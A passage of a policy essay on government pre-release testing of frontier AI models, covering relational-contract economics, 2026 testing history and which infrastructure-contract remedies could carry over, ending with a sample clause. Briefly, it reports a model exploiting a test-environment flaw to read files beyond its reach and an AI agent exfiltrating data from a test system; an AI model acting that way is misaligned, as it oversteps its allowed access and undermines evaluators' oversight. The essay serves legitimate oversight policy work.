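Liquidated damages are safer in this respect, because the parties agree on the sum beforehand and a court can decide whether a breach took place. Other sanctions would need comparable limits. Officials could be required to give written reasons, allow time to correct the breach, and lift the sanction once the developer provided the access it owed. Officials already in a dispute with the developer should not decide whether to sanction it. An administration could also quietly excuse a friendly developer for a breach it would punish in another. Publishing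 every waiver and sanction would make that favouritism harder to hide.

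## What keeps promises when no court will enforce them

By May 2026, developers had let CAISI complete more than 40 evaluations, although there was no known penalty for refusing. Economists' standard explanation for promises kept without a court to enforce them is the relational contract, an informal agreement that lasts because both sides value their future dealings (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, 2002). For example, a supplier delivers good parts this month because it wants the order next month.

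A promise that no court will enforce can cover things that a formal contract cannot, such as unhelpful answers from a developer's engineers, because testers can respond to what they see without having to prove it to a judge. But the promise holds only as long as the party that made it gains more from keeping it than from breaking it.

### When a promise holds

Suppose a developer can gain $70 million by skipping a test and releasing a model two weeks early, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that the government's cooperation is worth $10 million to the developer with each release, through free expertise, early warning of flaws and official goodwill, and that the government will end this cooperation permanently if the developer breaks a promise. Both figures are invented.

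Future benefits count for less than present ones. Let δ be the weight the developer puts on the next release, so that the release after that has a weight of δ², and so on. The future relationship is then worth 10 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals 10 × δ/(1 − δ). The promise holds if

gain from breaking it ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × value per release.

At δ = 0.9, the right side is 90, which is more than 70, so the developer keeps its promise. At δ = 0.8, it is 40, so the developer breaks it. The turning point is δ = 0.875. Baker and colleagues write the same condition with an interest rate *r*, using 1/*r* in place of δ/(1 − δ).

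Ordinary impatience would not bring δ down this far. With four releases a year and an interest rate of 10%, δ is about 0.98 and the right side is about 415. But the relationship may also end for reasons unrelated to the developer's conduct, for instance because a new minister closes the testing centre. If the chance of this is 5% per release, the right side falls to about 128. At 15% it falls to 49, which is too low to sustain the promise. In this example, the promise holds as long as the chance is no more than about 10% per release, or roughly one in three per year.

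The value per release must also be measured against what the developer would have without the agreement. If private evaluators could supply benefits worth 4, the government's cooperation adds only 6. The right side at δ = 0.9 is then 54, and the promise fails even though the developer is just as patient. Baker and colleagues find the same effect within firms, where having a mediocre market deal as a fallback can make a better informal arrangement with an employee impossible. Good private testing, though useful in itself, can therefore weaken a developer's reason to keep its promise to the government.

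In their model, the two sides can also pay each other, so a side that gains a lot from the relationship can share its gains with a side that is tempted to leave. Testing agreements usually have no fee. Suppose testing each release is worth 20 to the state but only 5 to the developer. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the developer would keep its promise only if it stood to gain no more than 45 by breaking it. If the state paid the developer 5 per release, that limit would rise to 90, and the state would still gain 15 per release. Giving developers more reason to keep their promises is a better argument for paying them than covering the cost of their tokens.

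*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) shows that the best self-enforcing arrangement is often simple, with the same terms every period and, where effort is hard to observe, just two levels of reward. Testers could decide after each release whether access had been good enough, then cooperate fully on the next one or not at all. Levin also finds that when one side cannot see the other's costs, it may do best to accept the same inefficient level of effort whatever those costs are. For testing, that could mean one modest package of access for every model, including models that the developer could easily have given more access to.

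The government also has promises to keep, such as protecting secrets and not using a frank technical briefing as grounds for a ban. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) examines what happens when one side has private knowledge of what it could get elsewhere. If that side sets the terms, it wants to understate its alternative so that the other side works hard for a promised reward, and then to break the promise. Similarly, officials who privately expected to use export controls could stress how much they relied on cooperation. Nothing public suggests that officials did this to Anthropic, but other developers have reason to consider the possibility.

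### Rivals, elections and staff

Competition raises the gain from skipping a test. It can also lower δ, because a company that thinks its next model could decide the race will care little about its later relations with testers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. If either company had waited two weeks for a test, the other would have had the market's attention to itself.

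Frequent releases, by contrast, raise δ. OpenAI published system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, for GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November. On this schedule, a developer that misleads testers in September will need them again within weeks, rather than a year later as it would with annual launches.

The American side gives developers less reason to count on a long relationship. Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, and draft bills to change that had not passed. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that built trust with technical staff at the Commerce Department may find that someone else now decides what happens to the test results.

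CAISI's directors have not stayed long, and unwritten understandings can be lost when one leaves, such as which findings a developer may see before other agencies do. Baker and colleagues point out that parties often need to understand an informal promise clearly even though no court will read it. A nonbinding memorandum is therefore worth writing, because a new official can at least see what the last one agreed to, although a phrase as vague as "priority technical access" would not help much.

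### Promises made in public, 2023 to 2025

After the Bletchley summit in November 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak presented the outcome as an agreement to test new models before their release. Politico reported the following April that UK AISI still lacked early access to most of the leading developers' models. But the Bletchley text didn't specify any models or dates, so it would have been hard to show that any one company had broken its word.

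Access then improved without any new penalty. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and by the end of the year the British and American institutes had together tested unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was honouring those commitments and that UK AISI and other outsiders had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google did not say when this testing took place, so its reply did not establish that UK AISI had tested the model before its release.

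In the simple model, a government that suspects a breach ends the relationship. DSIT instead went on to sign a wider memorandum with Google DeepMind before the end of 2025, containing the most specific promise of access in any of DSIT's three memoranda. It may have accepted Google's account, or preferred to settle the matter with a better promise. It may also have seen that cutting off Google would mostly hurt UK AISI, which would have lost access to one of the world's leading developers. A developer that knows this will have little fear of being cut off, which is the punishment that is supposed to make it keep its promises.

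### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

The most systematic evidence on voluntary promises concerns the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House starting in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

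The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Companies with more at stake in Washington may take their promises more seriously, but the early signatories also include the largest developers, which have more staff and more reason to write safety documents.

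Protecting model weights was the weakest area, and 11 companies scored zero on it. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure matches the scores they report for individual companies. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%.

The results on information sharing are the most relevant to testing agreements. All 16 companies had joined an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to the US institute's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through their agreements with the US institute. Joining a consortium requires little of a company, whereas sharing an unreleased model risks leaking something valuable.

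The study measures disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. It also cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but might have done so anyway because it is good advertising. Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making a commitment, companies publish what they have done to meet it. The signatories of the 2026 White House accord could do the same with little effort.

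### What is known about the 2026 releases

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is the best recent example of a developer giving up something valuable. According to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch on 26 June. At the government's request, it then limited the initial release to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were.

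British testers had wide access to some models this year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes UK AISI's evaluations of alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and monitorability (how easily an observer can detect misbehaviour). Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports the institute's tests of that model on simulated networks.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release. The company mentions an unnamed outside partner that saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. It also said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

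The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) contains the latest British results. Testers ran the models with cyber safeguards disabled on Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which they had planted no route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026.

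| Release | Government testing on the public record | Before release? | Access or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | Preview for the US government; flaws found by UK AISI | Yes | Capabilities and launch plans shown to US officials |
| Claude Opus 5, July | UK AISI | Very probably, since the results are in the system card | Simulated cyberattacks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | An unnamed outside partner, not known to be a government | Not by UK AISI | Unknown |
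| GPT-6 Astra, September | UK AISI | Yes | Alignment and monitorability; published cyber tests with safeguards disabled |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | White House request for US testing first | Reportedly not by UK AISI | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | UK AISI | Unclear | Cyber tests with safeguards disabled |

OpenAI clearly cooperated in the GPT-6.2 Astra tests, because a model without its safeguards can only have come through the company. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November and the institute published its results on 1 December, so the testers could have done all the work in the two weeks between those dates. Neither the institute's summary nor Engadget's report gives the date access began or how long it lasted.

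Less is public about Google DeepMind and xAI. Both agreed in May to give CAISI early access, but The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* names none of the models that CAISI had evaluated. The agreements alone do not show that CAISI had access to any particular Gemini or Grok model before customers did.

### Has access widened only where it was cheap?

The optimistic reading is that voluntary access works, since it has expanded without any developer having to be fined. The number of developers with testing agreements with the US institute rose from two at the end of 2024 to five by May 2026. UK AISI, which used to have little early access, now tests models with their safeguards off.

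A sceptic would answer that access has grown where developers had little to lose by granting it. The median attempt at Zero Energy used $168 of tokens, so 12 would cost around $2,000, and OpenAI learned a good deal in return. Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1 when granting it risked harming Anthropic, because the White House wanted American testing first. Mint quotes the director of UK AISI, Henry de Zoete, on the "trusted relationships" that let the institute test models across the industry. Anthropic had such a relationship with Britain, but it had far more to lose in its dealings with Washington.

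OpenAI may have restricted access to GPT-5.6 because it valued its relationship with the government or because it wanted to avoid a forced shutdown, and the public facts fit both explanations. Only selected users had the models for the first two weeks, which would have cost OpenAI up to $70 million at the invented price of $5 million a day. That cost seems to count against the sceptic, but OpenAI launched the models two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while that ban was still in force.

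The two readings differ less than they seem to, because the theory also predicts that developers will keep promises that require little of them and break those that require a lot. They differ on how much a promise can require before developers break it. On present evidence the sceptic has the better case, since there is no clear public example of a developer making a large sacrifice for a government test when it faced no official threat.

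Governments could help settle the matter by keeping a log of every model they asked to test, when access began, when the model launched publicly, and the reason for any refusal. Suppose CAISI had asked for 50 models and received 40. If the ten refusals were scattered among minor updates and busy weeks, administrative trouble would be a likely explanation. If they included most of the year's flagship models, the sceptic would be right. Governments could publish the log some months late to protect commercial secrets.

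The most informative cases would be those in which a rival was about to launch or testers found a flaw that took weeks to fix, because waiting would then lose the developer money. Britain is the better place to look for such cases because it has much less power than the US government to punish an American company, so cooperation there is less likely to be driven by fear. The White House reportedly dropped its objection to British testing in October. If Anthropic gives UK AISI its next Mythos model several weeks before launch, with safeguards off, that will be stronger evidence for voluntary access than another signed memorandum.

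## Which remedies from infrastructure contracts carry over

Developers have mostly cooperated with government testers when it demanded little of them. A contract to build a road or hospital sets out what each side can do if circumstances change or the other side falls short, so governments don't rely on goodwill alone. Lawyers could try to write eight of these remedies into a testing agreement, but each depends on a condition that may not hold there, such as a fee that the state can withhold or an asset that it will eventually own.

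Standard contracts show how the remedies work. The World Bank's *Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions* (2019) contains sample clauses for public-private partnerships (PPPs), which are long infrastructure contracts such as concessions. FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, publishes standard contracts that development banks favour for roads, bridges and dams. NEC4 is a British family of construction contracts. PF2 was the British government's model for privately financed schools, hospitals and prisons. The government stopped using it for new projects in 2018.

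The *Joint Submission to the World Bank on the Draft 2019 Guidance* (2019), by IISD, Foley Hoag, OSI and HBS, reports that an earlier edition of the World Bank's guidance drew a strong reaction from developing countries and civil society, and criticises how that edition divided risks and rewards between states and firms. A clause in the guidance is therefore good evidence of what investors will accept, but weaker evidence of what is fair to the public.

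### Early warnings and variations

Under NEC4, the builder and the client's project manager must each warn the other as soon as they learn of something that could raise the price, delay the work or make the finished structure perform worse. Rimkus' *NEC Contracts* explains that they don't have to be certain it will happen. They may also warn each other about anything else, including opportunities (NEC (2025)).

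A warning does not by itself change the price or the completion date, which can change only through a "compensation event", according to NEC's *Clause 60*. The contract lists these events, which include unexpected ground conditions, and the client can add others to suit the project (NEC's *Compensation events*). If the builder doesn't follow the procedure, for instance by not sending a quotation in time, the project manager must work out the change instead, according to NEC's advice to managers.

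Clients can also order changes. Under FIDIC's forms, the engineer who administers the contract can instruct the builder to add a drainage channel, for example. The builder normally has to build it, and the two sides settle the price afterwards. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is publicly known to have a power of this kind.

A testing agreement could require both a warning and extra tests when a model shows a new capability. If a developer's own tests suggest that a model could break into UK AISI's Zero Energy network, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, a warning would give the institute time to build a harder test.

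The main difficulty is that developers have less reason than builders to send the warning. Builders can get more time and money by reporting bad ground, but a developer that reports a dangerous ability in its model faces more testing. The agreement would have to make an early warning less burdensome for the developer than a late one, which it can do by starting the extra tests on the day of the warning.

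Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in 60 days, and a new ability requires 14 extra days of testing. If the developer tells testers about the ability on day 20, they finish on day 34 and the launch stays on schedule. If it waits until day 55, they finish on day 69 and the launch slips by nine days. At the hypothetical $5 million a day used earlier, that delay costs the developer $45 million.

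A developer could still withhold a warning. If a builder does this, NEC4 assesses the change as if the builder had given the warning that an experienced builder could have given. This works partly because a project manager can inspect the site and see what the builder must have known. The equivalent evidence about a model is in the developer's internal test logs, so testers would need audit access to them.

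The time limits would also have to be much shorter. When a change in the law affects a PPP, the World Bank's sample clause gives either side 30 business days to notify the other, then up to 30 more for them to agree on a response. This can total about 12 weeks, which is longer than the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. Two business days for the warning and three for planning the extra tests would be more realistic, and with these changes the remedy carries over.

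### An independent certifier

Many infrastructure contracts have an expert decide whether the work meets the specification. Under FIDIC's traditional form, the engineer certifies how much work the builder has done and the client pays accordingly. But the client appoints and pays the engineer. Vivian Ramsey, a former judge, writes in a foreword to the *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* by Nazzini and Macedo Moreira (2024) that doubts about engineers' independence were one reason for the rise of dispute boards.

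In PF2 projects, the public authority and the firm often appointed a certifier together. The certifier would inspect a new hospital, for example, and issue a certificate once it met the specification. The authority then began to pay for the hospital.

In a testing agreement, the certifier would decide whether the developer gave the agreed access and leave the testers to judge the model. Each day, the certifier could compare the logs with the agreed version, filter settings, speed and token budget. If a low rate limit spoiled four days out of 14, the certifier would approve ten and the developer would owe four more days of access. An expert can date or count most of these facts, so the job requires technical knowledge but little discretion.

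The certifier must also be independent. CAISI could not certify access to its own tests, because it would be tempted to blame the developer for its own delays. The government might still want CAISI to certify access to tests that another agency runs, such as those the National Security Agency could run under the June 2026 order.

Recent reports make CAISI a poor choice for that too. In November 2026, two former officials disclosed the request that its staff report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISI officials under Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.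 In about April, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI.

Cairncross was also among the officials who stopped CAISI from publishing assessments in June while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally.

These reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and none describes an official changing a test result. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was one reason for the move, and some people think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. But a certifier must be able to rule against the government, and staff would find that difficult if their manager had a stake in the ruling. Cairncross's office, for instance, reportedly made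 the September request to keep new models from UK AISI. Pressure could also favour developers. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials would mute findings to please the industry.

UK AISI should not certify its own access either, because it belongs to the department that signs Britain's memoranda with AI developers and seeks investment from the same companies.

Six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but these auditors will work for the developers. The White House accord specifies no single testing method for them, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

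A joint appointment would deal with both problems. The government and the developer would choose a certifier from an agreed list and split the fee, and neither could dismiss the certifier during a fixed term. Few people have the technical skills, a security clearance and no financial ties to either side, so the list might be short at first. But PF2 authorities and firms shared certifiers in much the same way, and the remedy carries over largely unchanged.

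### A standing dispute board

Settling some disagreements takes more judgement than reading a log. For example, a developer might refuse to share early checkpoints, citing security reasons that the testers consider an excuse. Large construction projects often send such disagreements to a dispute board, usually three experts who are appointed by the parties at the start and visit the site every few months. Some boards make recommendations, while others make decisions that bind the parties unless an arbitrator or court later changes them.

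The first formal dispute board is generally thought to be the one for the second bore of Colorado's Eisenhower Tunnel, which went out to bid in 1975. Glover (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards*, recounts that the state had paid about $50 million in claims on the first bore. On the second, the board went more than two years without a problem, then handled four small claims, the largest for $550,000. This is weak evidence that boards reduce claims, because it comes from one project and both sides already had good reason to avoid another expensive fight.

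Later evidence covers many more projects:

| Evidence | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 231 projects by the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation (DRBF), 2018 | Parties complied at once with 66% of 512 findings; 6% went to arbitration, and arbitrators overturned 1.4% | The foundation promotes dispute boards |
| Florida road projects, 2002 | Projects with boards finished 11.5 days late on average; those without finished 105.3 days late | The two groups of projects probably differed in other ways |
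| California highways | Arbitration filings fell from 57 in 1998 to an average of 17 in 2013–17, after boards became compulsory on large projects | Other changes may explain part of the fall |
| King's College London survey of practice in 2018–23 | 67% of individual respondents said that no more than 10% of decisions went on to court or arbitration | Respondents reported their own experience, and some may have counted the same board |

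Glover, who compiled the first three results, was president of the DRBF when he wrote. The Florida comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the projects with boards appear to have been much larger. Cost overruns averaged about $1.7 million, or 12%, with a board and $1.4 million, or 18%, without one, which implies average project sizes of roughly $14 million and $8 million.

California's records are especially useful because they show how often the losing side accepted the board's recommendation. The state accepted 57% of the recommendations that went against it, and contractors accepted 44% of those that went against them. The losing side therefore rejected about half of them, although many of the disputes must have ended without arbitration.

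The King's College survey compared how often parties comply with dispute boards' recommendations and with their binding decisions, which is relevant because many testing agreements are not binding. Among individuals who work with boards, such as lawyers and board members, 66% said parties complied with recommendations always or most of the time, and 70% said the same of binding decisions. Among companies and other organisations, the figures were 43% and 52%. Nazzini and Macedo Moreira conclude that boards are effective whether or not their findings bind the parties.

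That conclusion may not extend to AI testing. A builder who ignores a board's recommendation usually expects to face arbitration, where the arbitrator may well agree with the board, but a developer with a nonbinding memorandum faces nothing similar. The developer might still be embarrassed if a board publicly found that it had broken its promise, but the construction evidence can't show how much that would matter.

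Boards are also too slow for disputes over pre-deployment testing. In the survey, the process most commonly took 76 to 90 days, and FIDIC's 2017 forms allow 12 weeks for a decision, according to Mondaq's *Dispute boards the most important aspects you must know*. If testers had 14 days with a model before launch and a dispute arose on day three, the board could rule more than two months after the launch.

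Other procedures are faster. British law gives parties to most construction contracts the right to a provisional decision from an adjudicator, normally within 28 days. They used it 2,264 times in the year to April 2024, according to Construction Briefing's *Law* (2025). A special division of the Court of Arbitration for Sport aims to decide disputes at the Olympic Games within 24 hours. It can do this because the arbitrators are already in place and the questions are narrow, such as whether an athlete may compete tomorrow. A testing board could work similarly if its members had security clearance, could read the logs and had to decide only whether the developer must provide a particular kind of access.

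Cost is a common reason for rejecting dispute boards. Glover cites a study of 454 projects in which parties deleted or amended the dispute-board clause more often than any other part of the FIDIC contract. In the King's College survey, 85% of the organisations that had considered a board and rejected it gave cost as a main reason.

A dispute board for testing could be fairly cheap. Suppose one board served every developer and heard one dispute for each of 12 models a year, which is close to the average of 1.2 disputes per construction project in DRBF's *Dispute Board FAQs*. If three members each spent two days on a dispute at $3,000 a day, their fees would total $216,000 a year. A $25,000 retainer would bring the total to $241,000. The parties usually split this equally, so CAISI would pay about $120,000, or 1.2% of its annual budget. AI specialists might well charge more than $3,000 a day,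 but even three times the cost would be affordable. This remedy carries over if the parties require the board to decide disputes within days instead of months.

### Public notice and outside review of changes

Publicity makes one-sided renegotiations, like many of those in Latin America, harder to hide. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 usually requires a public body to publish a notice before significantly changing a contract. Chile's 2010 reform of its concession law added a standing technical panel and required firms to put larger extra works out to tender.

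Publication helps only if somebody reads the notice and can act on it. Legislators seem likely to do so for testing agreements. Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments, and British lawmakers complained publicly about Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a notice showed that testing of a model had fallen from 20 days to ten, legislators could ask ministers why.

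Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A notice that testers had dropped a particular biological test might help someone who wanted to misuse the model. But the number of days, the kinds of model covered and which party asked for the change are much less sensitive. A reviewer with security clearance could read the full text and report whether the public summary was accurate.

The testing centre should not control publication. White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May 2026 agreements while they completed the executive order, according to Hindustan Times. They could presumably suppress a notice of amended terms too. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would be a better publisher and reviewer. The National Audit Office could do the job in Britain, and both offices already handle sensitive material.

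Neither office would need the power to veto changes. If a developer and a tester urgently wanted to add a test, waiting for an auditor's approval could do more harm than good. The auditor could publish the notice within a few days and examine the reasons later. This remedy carries over largely unchanged, and it would be useful even for a memorandum that no court would enforce.

### Deductions from service payments

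For a PF2 hospital, the public authority paid one regular fee covering the building and its maintenance. If part of the building was unusable, the authority reduced the fee according to a formula in the contract.

Suppose the fee is $1 million a month and the contract assigns 30% of it to ten equally important operating theatres. If one theatre is closed for three days of a 30-day month, the authority deducts $1 million × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1, or $3,000. Contracts often multiply the deduction for essential rooms. The authority doesn't have to sue or prove how the closure harmed patients, and a firm that repairs the theatre quickly loses less.

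Withholding payment works only if the fee is large compared with what the firm saves by doing the job badly. Testing agreements usually have no fee. If the government started paying for compute, it would pay about $450,000 per model under the earlier estimate. Withholding all of that would hardly influence a developer that could gain $70 million by launching two weeks early.

Deductions therefore don't carry over. The certifier's power to reject a day of poor access has a similar effect without requiring a fee, because the developer loses time instead of money.

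### Performance bonds and money in escrow

A builder can go bankrupt halfway through a job, so clients often ask for financial security. Under FIDIC's contract forms, the builder typically provides a bank guarantee worth 5 to 10% of the contract price. Depending on the guarantee's wording, the bank pays when the client states that the builder has defaulted or only when the client proves it. On American public works, a surety company usually issues a bond instead. If the builder fails, the surety may compensate the client or hire another builder to finish the work. With escrow, a neutral agent holds a deposit and releases it under agreed rules.

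A surety can't hire another company to provide GPT-6.2, so under a testing bond it could only pay money. The bond would also cover only what the developer owes the government. If the government could claim $12 million for a missed test, a $140 million bond would not let it keep more than that, because a client that collects more than it is owed generally has to return the excess.

A bond mainly protects the government against a firm that can't pay, but the largest developers could easily pay $12 million. With a bond, the government wouldn't have to sue a company whose next model it wanted to test, although collecting on the bond would strain the relationship almost as much. The issuing bank would also charge an annual fee, even if nothing went wrong. At 1%, a $12 million guarantee would cost $120,000 a year.

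Escrow might make sense for a young company that could run out of money. It might also protect developers from leaks. Federal law stops US agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided, so they generally can't promise to cover unlimited losses. A fixed deposit would give the developer something if a tester leaked its model, though probably far less than it had lost. Neither bonds nor escrow carries over to the companies that train most frontier models, because neither solves an important problem for them.

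### Step-in rights

If the staff of a privately run prison lose control of it, the government can't wait for a court to award damages. Step-in rights let a public authority take over some or all of a firm's work, deal with the problem and then hand the work back. The World Bank recommends them for emergencies, threats to health, safety or the environment, and services the state has a legal duty to provide. The authority should be entitled to step in but not obliged to, and should do so only if it reasonably believes it is better placed than the firm to deal with the problem. The firm must usually help by providing access and staff.

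Who pays depends on who caused the problem. If the firm is in default, it normally bears the cost. French contracts sometimes cap its share, for instance at 15% of the project's price, and the Dutch model lets the authority recover its costs plus a surcharge from the firm. If the firm is not to blame, the authority should leave it no worse off than if nobody had stepped in.

The World Bank warns that step-in may be unsuitable if the authority neither has nor can hire the expertise to run the project. Taking over a test is very different from taking over a model because the two require different expertise.

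A testing agreement might require the developer to run certain tests itself, for example before most of its employees may use a new model. If the developer missed a test, government testers could run it on the developer's servers and charge the developer for the work. UK AISI and CAISI already have staff who can do this, the weights would stay on the developer's servers, and the takeover would last days or weeks.

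Testers would still need a working account, and a developer could defeat step-in by refusing to open one. Police can clear protesters from a construction site, but they can't easily make a company run a model with its filters off. Step-in therefore works better when a developer neglects its obligations than when it refuses to meet them. The agreement could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to keep a suitable account ready at all times and the certifier to check every month that it works.

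The contract should also state who is responsible if something goes wrong during a step-in. If an AI agent sent data out of the test system, as one did at UK AISI in July 2026, the developer could reasonably object to paying for the damage, even if the testers were there because it had missed a test. British PPP contracts may require an authority to follow good industry practice when it steps in and the firm is not at fault. Testers should accept that standard whether or not the developer is at fault.

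Taking over the model would mean running it, changing it or deciding who may use it. The government would need the weights, enough computers to serve the customers and the engineers who understand the system, many of whom could leave for a competitor. It would also become responsible for a product that businesses might depend on around the clock. Officials can stop a dangerous model without running it. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without taking over either.

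Lenders also have step-in rights. Banks often lend to a company that exists only to build and run one project, and they rely on the project's income for repayment. If the company is about to lose the contract, the banks may take over its role or find a replacement to keep the income coming. A testing agreement usually earns the developer nothing, so no bank has a similar reason to rescue it. A bank that had financed a data centre might be able to take over the building, but that would not give it the model. Step-in rights carry over only for tests.

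### Compensation on termination

When a state ends a 30-year road contract after five years, it gets a road that the firm and its banks have paid for. Public-private partnership (PPP) contracts therefore usually require the state to pay compensation, and the amount depends on why the contract ended. If the state changes its mind, it normally repays the project's debts and gives the shareholders something for their investment and lost profits. The firm gets less if it has defaulted. If a change in the law makes the contract impossible to perform, the firm gets the same compensation under the World Bank's scheme as it would if the state had defaulted.

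Governments accept these payments because they keep the asset and because banks might otherwise refuse to lend. Neither reason applies to testing, since the model stays with the developer and the agreement has no lenders.

But each party may still spend money that it can't recover if the other leaves. In the earlier example, the state spent $6 million on a laboratory that was useless without one developer's models. An agreement could require whichever side left early to repay part of what the other had spent specifically to work with it. If the amount owed started at the full cost and fell by a third for each year of use, a developer that left after one year would owe $4 million. If the government left early, it would repay the developer on the same terms for, say, a special interface that the developer's engineers had built for the testers.

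This would make it more expensive for a developer to threaten to leave once the laboratory existed. A court would also have less reason to treat the sum as a penalty, because it would reflect money actually spent. US research agreements could include only the developer's promise to pay, because a federal laboratory may accept money from its partner but may not pay its partner, so the government would need another kind of contract for its own promise.

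Compensation on termination carries over if it protects money spent on testing instead of paying for an asset that changes hands. A developer could try to avoid paying it by staying in the agreement but giving useless access. The parties could agree to treat the developer as having left if the certifier approves fewer than half of the testing days for two models in a row.

### The eight verdicts

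| Remedy | What it depends on | Does this hold for AI testing? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warnings and variations | A party that knows of the change and has a reason to report it | Developers know first but have little reason to report it | Carries over if changed: early warnings protect the launch date, and testers can check the logs |
| Independent certifier | An expert whom neither side controls | Yes, with a joint appointment outside CAISI and UK AISI | Carries over |
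| Standing dispute board | Trusted experts and enough time to decide | Experts are scarce, and the usual 12 weeks is too long | Carries over if changed: decisions within days |
| Publication and outside review of changes | Readers who can act, and terms that are safe to publish | Mostly, if an independent office publishes them | Carries over |
| Deductions from service payments | A fee that matters to the firm | No | Does not carry over |
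| Performance bonds or escrow | A debt to secure and a risk that the firm can't pay | Rarely, for the largest developers | Does not carry over |
| Step-in rights | Expertise and physical control | For a test, if an account is ready; not for a model | Carries over if changed: tests only |
| Compensation on termination | Spending that one side loses when the other leaves | Yes for laboratories and interfaces, but the state gains no model | Carries over if changed: the party that leaves repays testing costs |

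### A sample clause

The following clause combines the six remedies that carry over in some form. It assumes a binding agreement that defines the tests, access and costs. Its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. If either party learns that a model may be able to do something on the attached list that the Developer's earlier models could not, it will tell the other within two working days. This applies whether or not the Developer plans to release the model. The Tester may then require up to 14 extra days of testing, starting on the day of the warning.
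2. The parties will jointly appoint a Certifier who works for neither of them, and neither may dismiss the Certifier alone. A testing day counts only if the Certifier confirms that the Developer provided the agreed version, settings, speed and compute. A day that the Tester wastes also counts. The Developer will not release the model until the agreed number of days have counted, unless the Tester has missed its own deadline.
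3. Either party may refer a disagreement to a standing board of three experts. The board will decide within two working days, and the parties will follow its decision unless an arbitrator later changes it.
4. If the Developer fails to run a test that this agreement requires, the Tester may run it on the Developer's systems at the Developer's expense. The Developer will keep a working account ready for this purpose. The Tester will follow good security practice and may not copy or alter the model, or operate it for any other purpose.
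5. Within five working days of any change to this agreement, the public audit office will publish who asked for the change and how it affects the models, subjects and days of testing. The office may read the confidential terms and report to the legislature on whether the change was justified.
6. A party that ends this agreement early will repay what the other has spent specifically on it, less one-third for each full year of use. The Developer's duties will continue for any model already in training.

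## What changes when a statute stands behind the agreement

A statute can bind developers that would never sign the sample clause above. It also affects developers that would sign, because it changes what happens if negotiations fail, which economists call a party's outside option.

Suppose deep access to a model would cost the developer $4 million in staff time and bring it no benefit. (These figures are again invented.) If testing is voluntary, the developer refuses, because refusing costs it nothing. If a law lets officials demand the access, complying with a formal demand would cost the developer $6 million, because it would need lawyers and would have to work to the officials' timetable. The developer would rather volunteer the access for $4 million. Officials then never have to issue the demand, so anyone who judged the law by counting formal demands would wrongly conclude that it had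 achieved nothing.

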